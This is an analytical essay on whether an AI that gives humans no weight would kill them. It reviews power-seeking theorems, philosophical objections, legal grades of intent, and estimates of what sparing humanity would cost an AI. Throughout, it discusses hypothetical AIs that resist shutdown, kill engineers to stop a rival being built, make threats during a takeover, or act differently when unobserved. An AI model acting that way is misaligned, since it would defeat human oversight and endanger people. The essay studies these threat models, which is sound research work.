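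Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward there. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10. Power in this sense means having options and involves no control over anyone else.

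Turner and colleagues use a shuffling argument so that the result does not depend on which reward functions go into the average. They take any reward function and reassign its rewards among the states in every possible way. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the choice that leaves more options open as favour the choice that leaves fewer.

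In a small example, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward must end up in one of four permanent states: switched off, A, B or C. The states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Being switched off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent does best by avoiding it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, also proves a figure of at least three quarters for a small environment where the original theorem had guaranteed only a half. It adds that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately, since a living player can still reach a huge number of final positions.

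The agent in these proofs avoids being switched off even though it has no survival instinct. It does so because shutdown is only one of many possible states, and is unlikely to be the highest-ranked one under a goal that wasn't chosen with shutdown in mind.

The theorems describe what to expect when a goal comes from a process that takes no account of humans. Shuffling a reward function is such a process, because it treats states with living people in them like any other states. A particular shuffled function may still happen to favour or disfavour humans, so the theorems do not describe an agent whose weight on humans is exactly zero. In the environments they cover, most goals produced this way give an agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, and hostility plays no part in that reason.

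Showing that an agent would seek power does not show that it would harm people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not yet formally understand when or why power-seeking would disempower other agents. The 100-unit model assumes this conflict by having everyone draw on a shared budget.

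### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants that an AI will have desires, and that unless people design them carefully, we should treat them as a random draw from all possible desires. This is the premise that critics most often reject. Gallow then asks whether a rational agent with random desires would probably do what Bostrom predicts.

Gallow first objects to Bostrom's inference that an agent will pursue resources because they would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not trying to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and would probably fail. One might reply that getting resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent does not want, so anyone who says there are few is already assuming something about the agent's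 desires.

In the formal argument, Gallow disputes a second assumption, that an agent cares only about where it ends up and not about how it gets there. Gallow's descriptions of possible worlds therefore include the agent's own choices. For example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its calculations to take humanity apart. Gallow then assumes that the agent's desires are no more likely to favour one world than another, that the strength of its desire for a world is as likely to be a given amount above the average as below it, and that its desires about different worlds are independent.

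On these assumptions, an agent with random desires facing a one-off decision is just as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse, because every set of desires that favours A has an equally likely mirror image that favours B. This holds even if A is acquiring resources and B is dancing.

Gallow finds three biases. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. It also tends to prefer acts that give it more choices later, for much the same reason as in Turner and colleagues' theorems. In many decisions, it tends to protect its existing desires. Suppose an AI can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. Keeping them gives it the better of two outcomes instead of a single fixed one. If the values of all three outcomes come from the same random distribution, it keeps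 its desires two times out of three.

A preference for more choices does not always favour survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Many more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a random agent will probably start by playing. It is also unclear whether killing everyone would give an AI more choices, since other agents create decisions for it to make.

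Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the prediction of catastrophe. But a weak bias is not reassuring by itself. Gallow also proves that a random agent choosing among three acts has at least a 25 per cent chance of choosing any particular one, even if that act would kill everyone. The figure depends on how one divides up the agent's options, and Gallow offers no natural way to do that for the real world.

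### Tarsney's partial defence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) keeps the random goals but drops the assumption that desires about different outcomes are independent. The agent faces a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. It has more power at a position in the tree if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries from there, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome.

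If one position offers every lottery that another offers and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, as it might for an agent with more money or computing power, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. These results are close to true by definition, and Gallow had warned that a definition of power can make its usefulness trivial. Tarsney replies that the results also matter for risk, because an agent that is certain to prefer the more powerful position will accept a small enough chance of a bad outcome to reach it.

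Gallow's detailed worlds undercut both results. If every outcome records which act the agent chose, no two acts share an outcome, so the lotteries available after one can never include those available after the other. Tarsney also has a looser definition, which compares ranges after relabelling the outcomes. Under this definition, a random agent is still more likely to choose the position with the wider range if the narrower range, once relabelled, lies strictly inside the wider one. This agrees with Gallow's finding about later choices.

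Tarsney then proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer, which limits all such results. The kind of power an agent wants depends on how easy it is to please. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that is happy with only one outcome gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second.

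The limit matters less when an agent has a chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses. Whatever the agent's goal, no position is better than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney expects most agents to find such a chance tempting unless they already have very good prospects or trying would mean giving up too much. The theory might predict little about a world with many powerful agents.

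The claim that indifference is enough to cause extinction already assumes that the AI has overwhelming power, so Tarsney's result bears mainly on how an AI might come to have it. How the AI then treats people depends on its goal and on whether its power comes at their expense. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza all want the same toppings, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something else. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. Agents become rivals for power when they want different things and will not give way.

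### The trouble with counting outcomes

Suppose an AI has absolute power and a random goal of Tarsney's kind. By symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, so the chance that humans survive is the share of outcomes in which they are alive. That share depends on which outcomes are listed, and the mathematics does not determine the list. If there are four outcomes and humans are alive in two, the chance is a half. If the list includes every way of arranging the matter in the solar system, the chance is close to zero, because hardly any arrangement contains living people.

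*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) uses this kind of dependence on the number of states to argue against Turner and colleagues. Thorstad replaces the single state of being switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for example, count sheep forever. In the case with four permanent states, replacing shutdown with 97 kinds of sheep-counting would make one of them the best state for 97 per cent of the shuffled goals. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. If a clever agent would instead see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and the original result about shutdown is weakened too.

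More broadly, Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe requires agents that would pursue power until humanity permanently lost its own, not just agents that value power. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. In the terms used here, such scruples are positive weights, and an AI with no weight on humans would lack them, at least where they concern human welfare. This objection is therefore a reason to doubt that AI will be indifferent, but it does not establish what an indifferent AI would do.

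Other philosophers have questioned the remaining parts of instrumental convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Gallow had kept only one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

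### From ideal agents to trained ones

All these results concern agents that choose perfectly by some standard. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman systems produced by training are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that agents in most real tasks lack some of the information they have in the model. They still expect their main conclusions to carry over. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of arguments that training must produce such agents.

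A better model of imperfect choice would still need to explain where goals come from. Developers do not shuffle rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, though they add that it may be hard to specify a reward that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Thorstad compares a trained AI to a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Listing more crimes the person could commit increases the share of shuffled values that favour crime, but it does not make the person more likely to become a criminal, because upbringing does not shuffle values at random.

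The comparison shows that a count of possible goals is not a probability, but it doesn't establish that training resembles a good upbringing. Thorstad's view that a superintelligence would learn enough morality is a separate claim about how AI systems develop. A system might learn what people value without coming to value it.

Estimating the probability of power-seeking requires knowing how likely training is to produce each kind of goal and what an agent would have to risk to gain power. Tarsney leaves both questions to future research, but remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence would seek power should worry people. In the 100-unit model, anyone who knows w can work out what the AI does, but no theorem here derives w from how developers train a system. Gallow recommends studying actual AI systems to find out whether they have desires and, if so, what those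 desires are.

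## Whether "indifferent AI" is a coherent category

Gallow's advice to study what AI systems desire assumes that they have desires. People usually call someone indifferent only if that person could have cared. A landslide, for example, is not indifferent to the village below it, because it has no attitudes. If AI systems also have no attitudes, "an indifferent AI" may not describe anything that could exist.

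### Whether a machine can be indifferent

New York's highest court had to decide a similar question about a person. In 2003 Larry Feingold, a lawyer, tried to kill himself with gas in his twelfth-floor flat. A spark, apparently from the refrigerator, caused an explosion that badly damaged the neighbouring flats, but nobody else was seriously injured. The charge required "depraved indifference to human life". The trial judge found that Feingold had been absorbed in his own troubles and had not disregarded his neighbours' lives, but convicted him because an older precedent treated indifference as a feature of the circumstances rather than of the mind. The higher court reduced the conviction. Smith (2006) wrote for the majority in *People v Feingold* that words like "does not care" can only describe a state of mind. Judge Ciparick dissented, arguing that failing even to think about the danger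 could be enough.

The claim about AI rests only on a fact about behaviour, so it doesn't depend on who was right. An agent gives humans no weight if its choices never depend on whether people live, except where their survival affects something else it is pursuing. In principle, an observer could test for this by offering the agent pairs of options that differ only in whether people survive, and checking that it shows no consistent preference.

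A landslide would pass this test too, so it helps to separate two cases. An agent that models humans but gives them no weight can work out where they live, predict that they will resist, and plan around them, which a system with no attitudes at all cannot do. Villagers can divert a landslide with a ditch because the landslide will not look for a way round it. An AI with overwhelming power would almost certainly model people, since it could hardly defeat them without predicting what they would do. But the behaviour would be fatal in either case. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people starve because of a whole economy of machines, which need not have a mind of its own.

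None of this requires consciousness. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, argues in *Is the worry that AI will become malevolent or conscious?* that subjective experience may matter morally but does not lead an AI to make harmful plans. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that the score developers use in training, the instruction a user gives, and the objective that best describes what the system does can all differ. The weight a system gives humans is part of the last of these, so a training score that leaves humans out does not guarantee a system that gives them no weight.

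Lawyers already infer intention from conduct, and Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose doing the same for AI systems. They would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five features: whether it pursues a stable purpose, anticipates consequences, acts unprompted, persists through interruptions, and keeps its means consistent with its ends. The average is the system's level of "functional intentionality". Their hypothetical contract-drafting assistant scores about 3. They have not yet validated the test, but it shows how someone could measure goal-directed behaviour without settling whether the system has experiences.

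A high score on a test would not show what the system cares about, since a devoted nurse and a poisoner might both get full marks. *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) raises this problem for the usual warning signs of dangerous AI, such as planning and an understanding of power, which would fit an altruistic AI as well as a hostile one. It concludes that researchers need indicators of how AI agents feel. That seems to ask for too much, because the nurse and the poisoner differ in what they do when a patient's life is at stake and nobody is watching. This difference would be hard to test for in a clever AI, which might suspect that it was being watched.

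The word "indifferent" still sounds odd when applied to a machine, and the philosopher Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1963) suggests why. Strawson argues that people demand some goodwill from those they deal with and resent its absence. Calling a person indifferent is partly a complaint that the person has not met this demand. Towards someone who cannot meet it, people tend to take what Strawson calls the objective attitude, and treat that person as something to manage or avoid. He writes that they can fight such a person but cannot quarrel with them. The claim about indifferent AI is compatible with taking this attitude towards a superintelligence, because it uses "indifferent" as a description without the complaint.

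Eden's *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* uses "indifferent" more loosely, extending it to a well-meaning superintelligence that does not know humanity's core values. Such an AI could do terrible harm, but it gives weight to people and is mistaken about what is good for them. Better information might correct its behavior, whereas an AI that gives people no weight could learn everything about what they value and behave no better.

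### Hostile conduct and hostile motives

An AI that killed engineers to stop them from building a rival would have to find them, outwit them and overcome their defences. The engineers would see it as an enemy, and might reasonably question whether it makes sense to call it indifferent to them.

The remaining difference between an indifferent AI and a hostile one is motive. Conduct is hostile if it aims at someone's defeat or death, while a motive is hostile if the agent wants the harm for its own sake. A soldier can shoot at strangers without wishing them ill, and would stop if the war ended. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same distinction for an AI that resists being switched off: people can get in the way of its task without the AI representing them as enemies.

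Some of the disagreement is only about words. *Godseed* (2014), a paper on what goals to give a very powerful AI, lists being indifferent to your suffering or death among malevolent acts. By that definition, every indifferent AI is malevolent. Indifference and hostility would still lead to different behaviour, so people would need new words to distinguish them.

The *Model Penal Code*, a template that many American states have adopted at least in part, sets out four grades of criminal fault. An AI that gave humans no weight could fit any of them, though only by analogy, because AI systems are not legal persons and the Code's definitions refer to a conscious mind.

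| Grade of fault | The person's attitude to the death | What an indifferent AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Aims to cause it | Kills engineers who could build a rival |
| Knowledge | Is aware that it is practically certain | Covers the world's farmland with solar panels |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Runs an experiment that it expects to have a one in ten chance of killing people |
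| Negligence | Should be aware of such a risk but is not | Heats the planet without working out what the heat does to people |

The distinction between purpose and knowledge roughly matches the one between instrumental harm and side-effect harm, but not the one between hostility and indifference. Killing out of hatred and killing for convenience both count as purpose, because the definition concerns what the killer aimed to do, not why. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), legal scholars consider intending something as a means equivalent to intending it directly.

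New York's law also shows why "indifferent" sounds wrong for an AI that hunts engineers. The state's judges contrast indifference to a victim's life with the intent to take it, so a deliberate killing cannot be a depraved-indifference killing. Indifference in this sense means not caring whether the victim dies on that occasion. The AI does care whether the engineers die, because dead engineers cannot build a rival. It is still indifferent in another sense, since it gives no weight to their lives apart from what they might do.

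The knowledge grade covers most of the side effects described earlier. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) analyses a standard example in which the owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance. The owner does not want the passengers to die but knows that they will if the bomb explodes. English law calls this oblique intent, and it can be enough for murder.

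Ashton defines the idea in a way that would apply to a machine. An agent pursuing one result obliquely intends a side effect if that side effect is likely enough, either overall or in the cases where the agent gets the result it wants. The second condition covers an owner whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the passengers will die if the plan works. Similarly, an AI might give its plan to surround the Sun only a small chance of success and still obliquely intend everyone's death. Whether the side effect counts as obliquely intended doesn't depend on how much the agent values the victims' lives.

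As AI systems become better at prediction, pursuing the same goal can therefore involve a higher grade of culpability. *Operational Agency* (2026), a proposal for tracing legal responsibility for what AI systems do, considers a system whose goal is to maximise user engagement at all costs. The paper suggests that if this goal foreseeably leads to harmful content, it may point to recklessness or negligence. A superintelligence with the same goal would know how the content would affect people, so it would be acting with knowledge, although its motive would be no more hostile.

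The law treats killing with extreme indifference about as seriously as killing on purpose. Under Article 210 of the *Model Penal Code*, on criminal homicide, killing is murder, a first-degree felony, if someone does it purposely or knowingly, or recklessly in circumstances that show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". Other reckless killings are manslaughter.

Philosophers trace the doctrine of double effect to Thomas Aquinas. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, it can permit a harm that someone foresees as a side effect of doing good, even where it would forbid causing the same harm as a means. In the usual example, one pilot bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die, while another bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many people think only the first could be justified, even if both kill the same number.

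An indifferent AI could not use this defence. The doctrine requires a good end important enough to justify the harm, and plausible versions also require the agent to minimise the harm. More paperclips would not justify billions of deaths, and an agent that places no weight on humans would not give up a single paperclip to reduce the number of deaths.

The doctrine also doesn't clearly separate means from side effects in some cases. If an AI burned the whole biosphere for fuel, it would intend to burn human bodies, but one could argue that it did not intend the people to die. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution. Ordinary judgement is also unreliable here, because people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the encyclopedia. Survivors of an AI catastrophe would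 probably say that the AI had meant to hurt them, whatever its motives.

An AI's motive would make no difference to the people it killed. Strawson remarks that having your hand stepped on may hurt just as much whether the other person was careless or malicious. But the motive matters to anyone trying to predict the AI or bargain with it. If engineers lost their laboratories and could never build a rival AI, an indifferent AI would have one less reason to kill them, while a hostile AI would still try to.

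The effect on bargaining follows from the scoring rule. Suppose that people offer an AI a payment worth p to it in exchange for their lives. Sparing them costs the AI c, and w is its weight on human survival. It accepts if

p > c − w

If c is 1, an indifferent AI accepts any offer worth more than 1, while an AI with a weight of −5 accepts only offers worth more than 6. The indifferent AI is therefore easier to bargain with, but this would mostly help before it had overwhelming power. After that, it could usually take whatever people had to offer.

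### How close to zero counts as zero

Complete indifference to humans is one point on a continuous scale, and developers who were not aiming for it would be unlikely to hit it. They train their systems on vast amounts of human writing, much of it about what people want and how they treat each other. Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks a misaligned AI might develop preferences about humans specifically because humans were so prominent in its training. He doubts this will be a large factor but does not dismiss it.

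Christiano goes further in the discussion below *But why would the AI kill us?*. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident an AI did not care about people at all. Preferences seem to form in messy ways, and there are many ways an AI could care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He does not assume the caring would be friendly, and one reason he gives for why an AI might kill people is that it may "just not like humans very much".

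If Christiano is right, an argument about AIs with a weight of exactly zero may not apply to any AI that anyone will ever build. The wider definition of indifference avoids this problem by including weights too small to change what the agent does. Under this definition, an agent counts as indifferent if resetting its weight to exactly zero would not change its choices about whether people live.

An agent spares people if c is less than w, so resetting w to zero changes the decision only if c lies between zero and w. In the table, a negative c means people are useful to the agent.

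| Cost of sparing people | Weight −2 | Weight 0 | Weight +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | kills | kills | kills |
| 1 | kills | kills | spares |
| −1 | kills | spares | spares |
| −5 | spares | spares | spares |

All three agents kill people in the top row and spare them in the bottom row. Their attitudes to humans affect the outcome only in the middle rows, where the stakes are small enough for a weight of 2 to matter. The hostile agent acts differently from the indifferent one only when people are slightly useful to it, and then it kills them anyway.

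The label therefore depends on the situation as well as on the agent. An AI with a weight of 2 is indifferent, in this wider sense, when sparing people would set back its other goals by 5, perhaps because it is at war with another AI and cannot risk any delay. If the war ended and the setback fell to 1, the AI would spare people and the label would no longer fit, even though its goals had not changed.

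Used this way, "indifference" can include caring a great deal about the victims. In Ashton's example, the insurance money is worth 100 to the owner of the plane and a day's shopping is worth 1, while the passengers' deaths count as a loss of some unspecified size. The owner plants the bomb as long as that loss is less than 99. If the loss were 98, the owner would be giving the deaths almost as much weight as the money, and few people would call that indifference. The owner would still plant the bomb, though, and the passengers would die just as they would if the owner had never thought about them.

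A more serious problem is that the wider definition makes the claim nearly a truism, since an AI that cares too little about people to spare them will not spare them. The claim has more content if the AI gives people a weight of exactly zero, because such an AI would kill them if sparing them took any resources at all. But there may be no real system like that. Many real systems could fit the wider definition, and the interesting question is then almost entirely whether a real AI would care enough about people to give up the resources needed to spare them. Christiano believes this would take a minute share of an AI's resources, so even a very faint preference for sparing people would be enough.

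### Whether a hostile AI would be worse

Under the scoring rule, a hostile agent wants people dead. Most human malice is different, since someone who hates an enemy may prefer that the enemy live and suffer.

To allow for this, replace H, which records only whether humans survive, with a measure of their welfare. Welfare is zero if there are no people, positive if their lives are good, and negative if their lives are worse than not existing. Suppose an AI could keep humanity alive at a welfare of −50, but doing so would set its other goals back by 10 units. An indifferent AI would gain nothing to offset that loss, so it would let people die. An AI that puts a weight of −1 on welfare would gain 50 units from their misery, a net gain of 40, so it would keep them alive. An AI with a weight of −0.1 would gain only 5 units, so it would let them die, just as the indifferent one would.

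Strong hostility could therefore prevent extinction but produce something worse. An indifferent AI has no such reason to keep anyone in misery, though it might still hurt people as a means to something else. Christiano expects that a fairly weak AI might make and carry out threats during a takeover to force people to back down. Once it had overwhelming power, it would no longer need to threaten anyone.

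Some researchers take malicious AI seriously enough to look for ways to prevent it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as wanting to frustrate what others want as an end in itself, at least under some conditions. Training could favour spite by accident. If developers select agents for outperforming their competitors, an agent can succeed by making the others do worse. The Center suggests avoiding this kind of selection where agents are trained together, and filtering out human feedback that might reward spite.

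Such changes could do harm. If misaligned competitors thought an AI that shares human values was less spiteful, they would have less to fear from treating it badly and might make it worse offers. The researchers still consider reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to harm, and expect it to matter most if attempts to align AI fail. In effect, they are trying to make sure that an AI that does not care about people at least does not hate them. If indifference is enough to cause extinction, their work could succeed in sparing people a terrible existence and people could still be killed.

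### Indifference to shutdown and to survival

AI researchers also use "indifference" for two properties that they would like a system to have. Neither concerns its attitude to humans.

An agent is indifferent to shutdown if it expects the same score whether or not people switch it off. It then has nothing to gain by resisting them or by provoking them into switching it off. Omohundro's chess robot is not indifferent to shutdown, because it would win fewer games if unplugged.

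The other property is indifference to one's own survival. Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, compares two states of the world, s and s′, that are identical except that the agent is running in one and not in the other. If U is the agent's utility and G is how well the state achieves its final goal, the agent is existentially indifferent when

U(s) − U(s′) = G(s) − G(s′)

The agent values its own operation only as a means to its goal. Mao contrasts this with corrigibility, which means accepting human correction. A corrigible system defers to people but may still value its own survival, and Mao wants to remove that value.

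The formula alone removes very little of the danger. The chess robot already satisfies it, because its only goal is to win games, yet it resists being unplugged. Mao accepts that an existentially indifferent system may act to keep itself running when this serves its goal. To prevent this, Mao adds a separate constraint that stops the system, when it plans, from treating its own existence as something it can change.

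An AI could have both properties and still give humans no weight. It would let anyone switch it off, but until someone did, it would still have the same reasons to take the farmland.

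## How little concern for humans would be enough to spare them

Whether slight concern for humans would protect them depends partly on how much an AI would have to give up to spare them. People who have tried to estimate this mostly agree that it would be very little. They disagree about whether an AI would care even that much, and whether it would care in a way that keeps people alive.

### The price of leaving people alive

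In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing humans. Most of this gain comes from saving time, because an AI that kept Earth livable would have to build up its industry more slowly. He guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and thought MIRI's picture of much faster growth implied a delay of only hours or days.

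A month's delay matters only because galaxies move out of the AI's reach while it waits. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the galaxies now within reach become unreachable at a steady rate over ten billion years. The AI would then lose one part in 120 billion of them by waiting a month, which falls within Christiano's range. Guarding against human rebels would add very little to this loss. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources on this and face less than one chance in a billion of serious trouble.

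A trillionth of what humanity has is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people willingly spend far more than that on things such as preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

If sparing humans would take so little of an AI's resources, even its faintest preference about people would matter more than anything it could gain from their land or atoms. A weight of two billionths on their survival would save everyone. A tiny dislike could also lead the AI to kill people it would otherwise have kept because they were slightly useful. Christiano objected that Soares had explained what happens if the weight is zero but had said almost nothing about whether it would be zero. He could imagine someone putting the chance that an AI cares a little as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10.

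He then listed the main reasons an AI might kill humanity:

- AIs are at war with each other, and each has to grow quickly or seize resources from people in order to win.
- A fairly weak AI kills people during a takeover, because it has to carry out threats or cannot otherwise be sure that they are harmless.
- An AI wants something that conflicts with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or be too impatient to accept any delay, or dislike humans.
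- An AI does not care about people at all and kills them incidentally for resources.

Christiano considered war the most likely of these, and thought complete indifference less likely than any of the other three.

In his ranking, Christiano counts an AI as indifferent only if it places exactly zero weight on humans. Under the wider definition, an AI that cares slightly about people but kills them because it is at war, vulnerable or impatient is also indifferent. Dislike of humans is the only cause on the list that counts as hostility. The ranking is therefore a reason to doubt that many AIs would place exactly zero weight on humans, but little reason to think that hostility would be the usual cause of death.

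Soares had written in the essay that making an AI care even a tiny bit about humans is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals. Replying to Christiano, he conceded that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing them.

### Seventy-seven dollars

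Yudkowsky's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* responds to people who believe that the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for Earth's sunlight, and would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the energy it could otherwise collect. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then had about $170 billion, and the same fraction of his fortune was $77. Yudkowsky observes that Arnault will not send you $77 just because he is rich.

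The fraction is easy to check. Earth blocks a disc of sunlight with the planet's own radius, R. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d from the Sun to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of that radius. The share that Earth catches is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

With R at 6,400 kilometres and d at 150 million kilometres, the share is 4.55 parts in ten billion. That share of $170 billion is indeed about $77.

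Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One pointed out that he has donated tens of millions of dollars, so a prediction that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been correct. Yudkowsky had tried to prevent this objection by explaining his narrower claim that Arnault can spend $77 on anything he likes but will not spend it on a goal he has no interest in, however rich he is. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random until he was broke, he would pay for only about two billion things, and there are far more possible things than that.

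Another reader thought the comparison unfair because people would be asking the AI to let them keep something they already had, rather than asking for a gift, and a real billionaire might well respect that. This distinction would help people if the AI gave some weight to leaving existing creatures alone. If it gave that no weight, it would see no difference between giving people sunlight and letting them keep it.

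The size of the solar system would not protect humans from an AI that gave their survival no weight. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that did care would not need a large solar system to keep people alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight Earth absorbs.

None of this answers Christiano, as another reader complained. Yudkowsky's fraction lies within Christiano's range, and both expect an AI that gives humans no weight to take the sunlight. They disagree about how likely an AI is to give humans a weight of more than about a billionth, and the example of Arnault has no bearing on that.

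Measuring the sacrifice in sunlight also overstates it for an AI that could travel to other stars. Ryan Greenblatt estimates that leaving humans a whole star would take up far less than one part in a hundred billion billion of what such an AI could eventually have. For an AI that wanted resources on that scale, nearly all of the sacrifice would be the delay at the start.

People might hope to buy their sunlight instead. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, efficient Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour and inefficient Sylvania needs 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

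But this calculation compares trading only with leaving Sylvania alone, and omits the option of taking its land and putting something more productive there. One critic replied that taking the land has risks, since people would fight back and other AIs might stop trusting an AI that robbed its neighbours. The critic added that even if the AI's losses from an attack were small, its gains might be smaller still. This is a good argument if the AI has rivals or could lose a fight, but a much weaker one if it has overwhelming power.

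### A share of everything or a fixed price

Greenblatt makes the same argument as Christiano in his notes on deaths from AI takeover, but one reader objected that caring slightly about something doesn't imply spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than a hundredth of it on apples. Similarly, a billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, and an AI that liked having humans around might still prefer the galaxy.

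In another reader's example, the AI loses 1 point for each human death and gains 1,000 points for each star it can use. It would lose 8 billion points by killing everyone. That is much more than one solar system is worth and much less than the whole reachable universe is worth, so the AI in this example would accept a slower start to keep people alive.

But at those values the AI would give up at most 8 million stars to save everybody. If keeping Earth livable meant losing even a hundredth of a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, the AI would kill all eight billion people, even though it minded each death. The same faint concern would lead the AI to give up more stars if it valued each extra galaxy less than the one before, as the AI in the 100-unit model did with its factories.

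In the discussion of his Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt answered that he means a different kind of concern, in which an AI would use a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, however much it turned out to have. He thinks this kind is natural because even people who try to do the most good overall would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not behave this way and would have no reason to favour humans.

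His critic thought this kind of concern was plausible in humans and committees but unlikely in systems that developers train by reinforcement to succeed. Arithmetic about galaxies cannot resolve their disagreement, which is about what training produces. Neither of them cited an experiment.

### The right form of caring

In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a definite preference about humans would probably go wrong. They imagine an AI that picks up millions or billions of preferences from its surroundings, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It devotes a billionth of the universe to this. They then describe what might follow:

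- The AI grants any wish that anyone makes, and humanity dies the first time somebody wishes for its destruction.
- It stores people as digital minds in a simulated world, where whoever first learns to control the world becomes dictator until the stars burn out.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It counts nearly all animals as people and builds a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them.

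Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations and expect the truth to be stranger, because an AI's preferences would interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat animals alive if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to make a few changes to them. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would pick up preferences so freely. They suspect that doing so is a human quirk rooted in peer pressure and tribal life.

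This argument gives more reason to doubt that the future will be good than to doubt that humans will survive. In most of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, somebody is still alive, if only as a digital mind, so the result is closer to disempowerment than to extinction. They also doubt that an AI would keep even a few happy humans in a terrarium, but they base this on how strange they expect AIs to be, and the examples do not establish it.

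Greenblatt thinks a simpler kind of concern is plausible. If humans met weaker aliens who wanted to go on living on their own planet, he doubts that humans would do anything to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. An AI with the same attitude could find out what people objected to and refrain from doing it, without needing a detailed theory of human welfare. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay suggests that an AI might similarly learn from human culture to respect the boundaries of creatures that already exist. Such an AI would never go out of its way to create humans, but it would avoid harming those already alive.

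Greenblatt's opponents answer that respect for what existing creatures want is one of a vast number of attitudes a mind could have, and that humans are only one example of how a mind can turn out. One of them adds that if training produced this attitude so easily, making AI safe would be fairly easy too, since developers would only have to strengthen it. But Greenblatt claims only that ordinary commercial training is reasonably likely to produce a weak version, which could be true even if nobody knows how to produce a strong one.

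### Greenblatt's estimate

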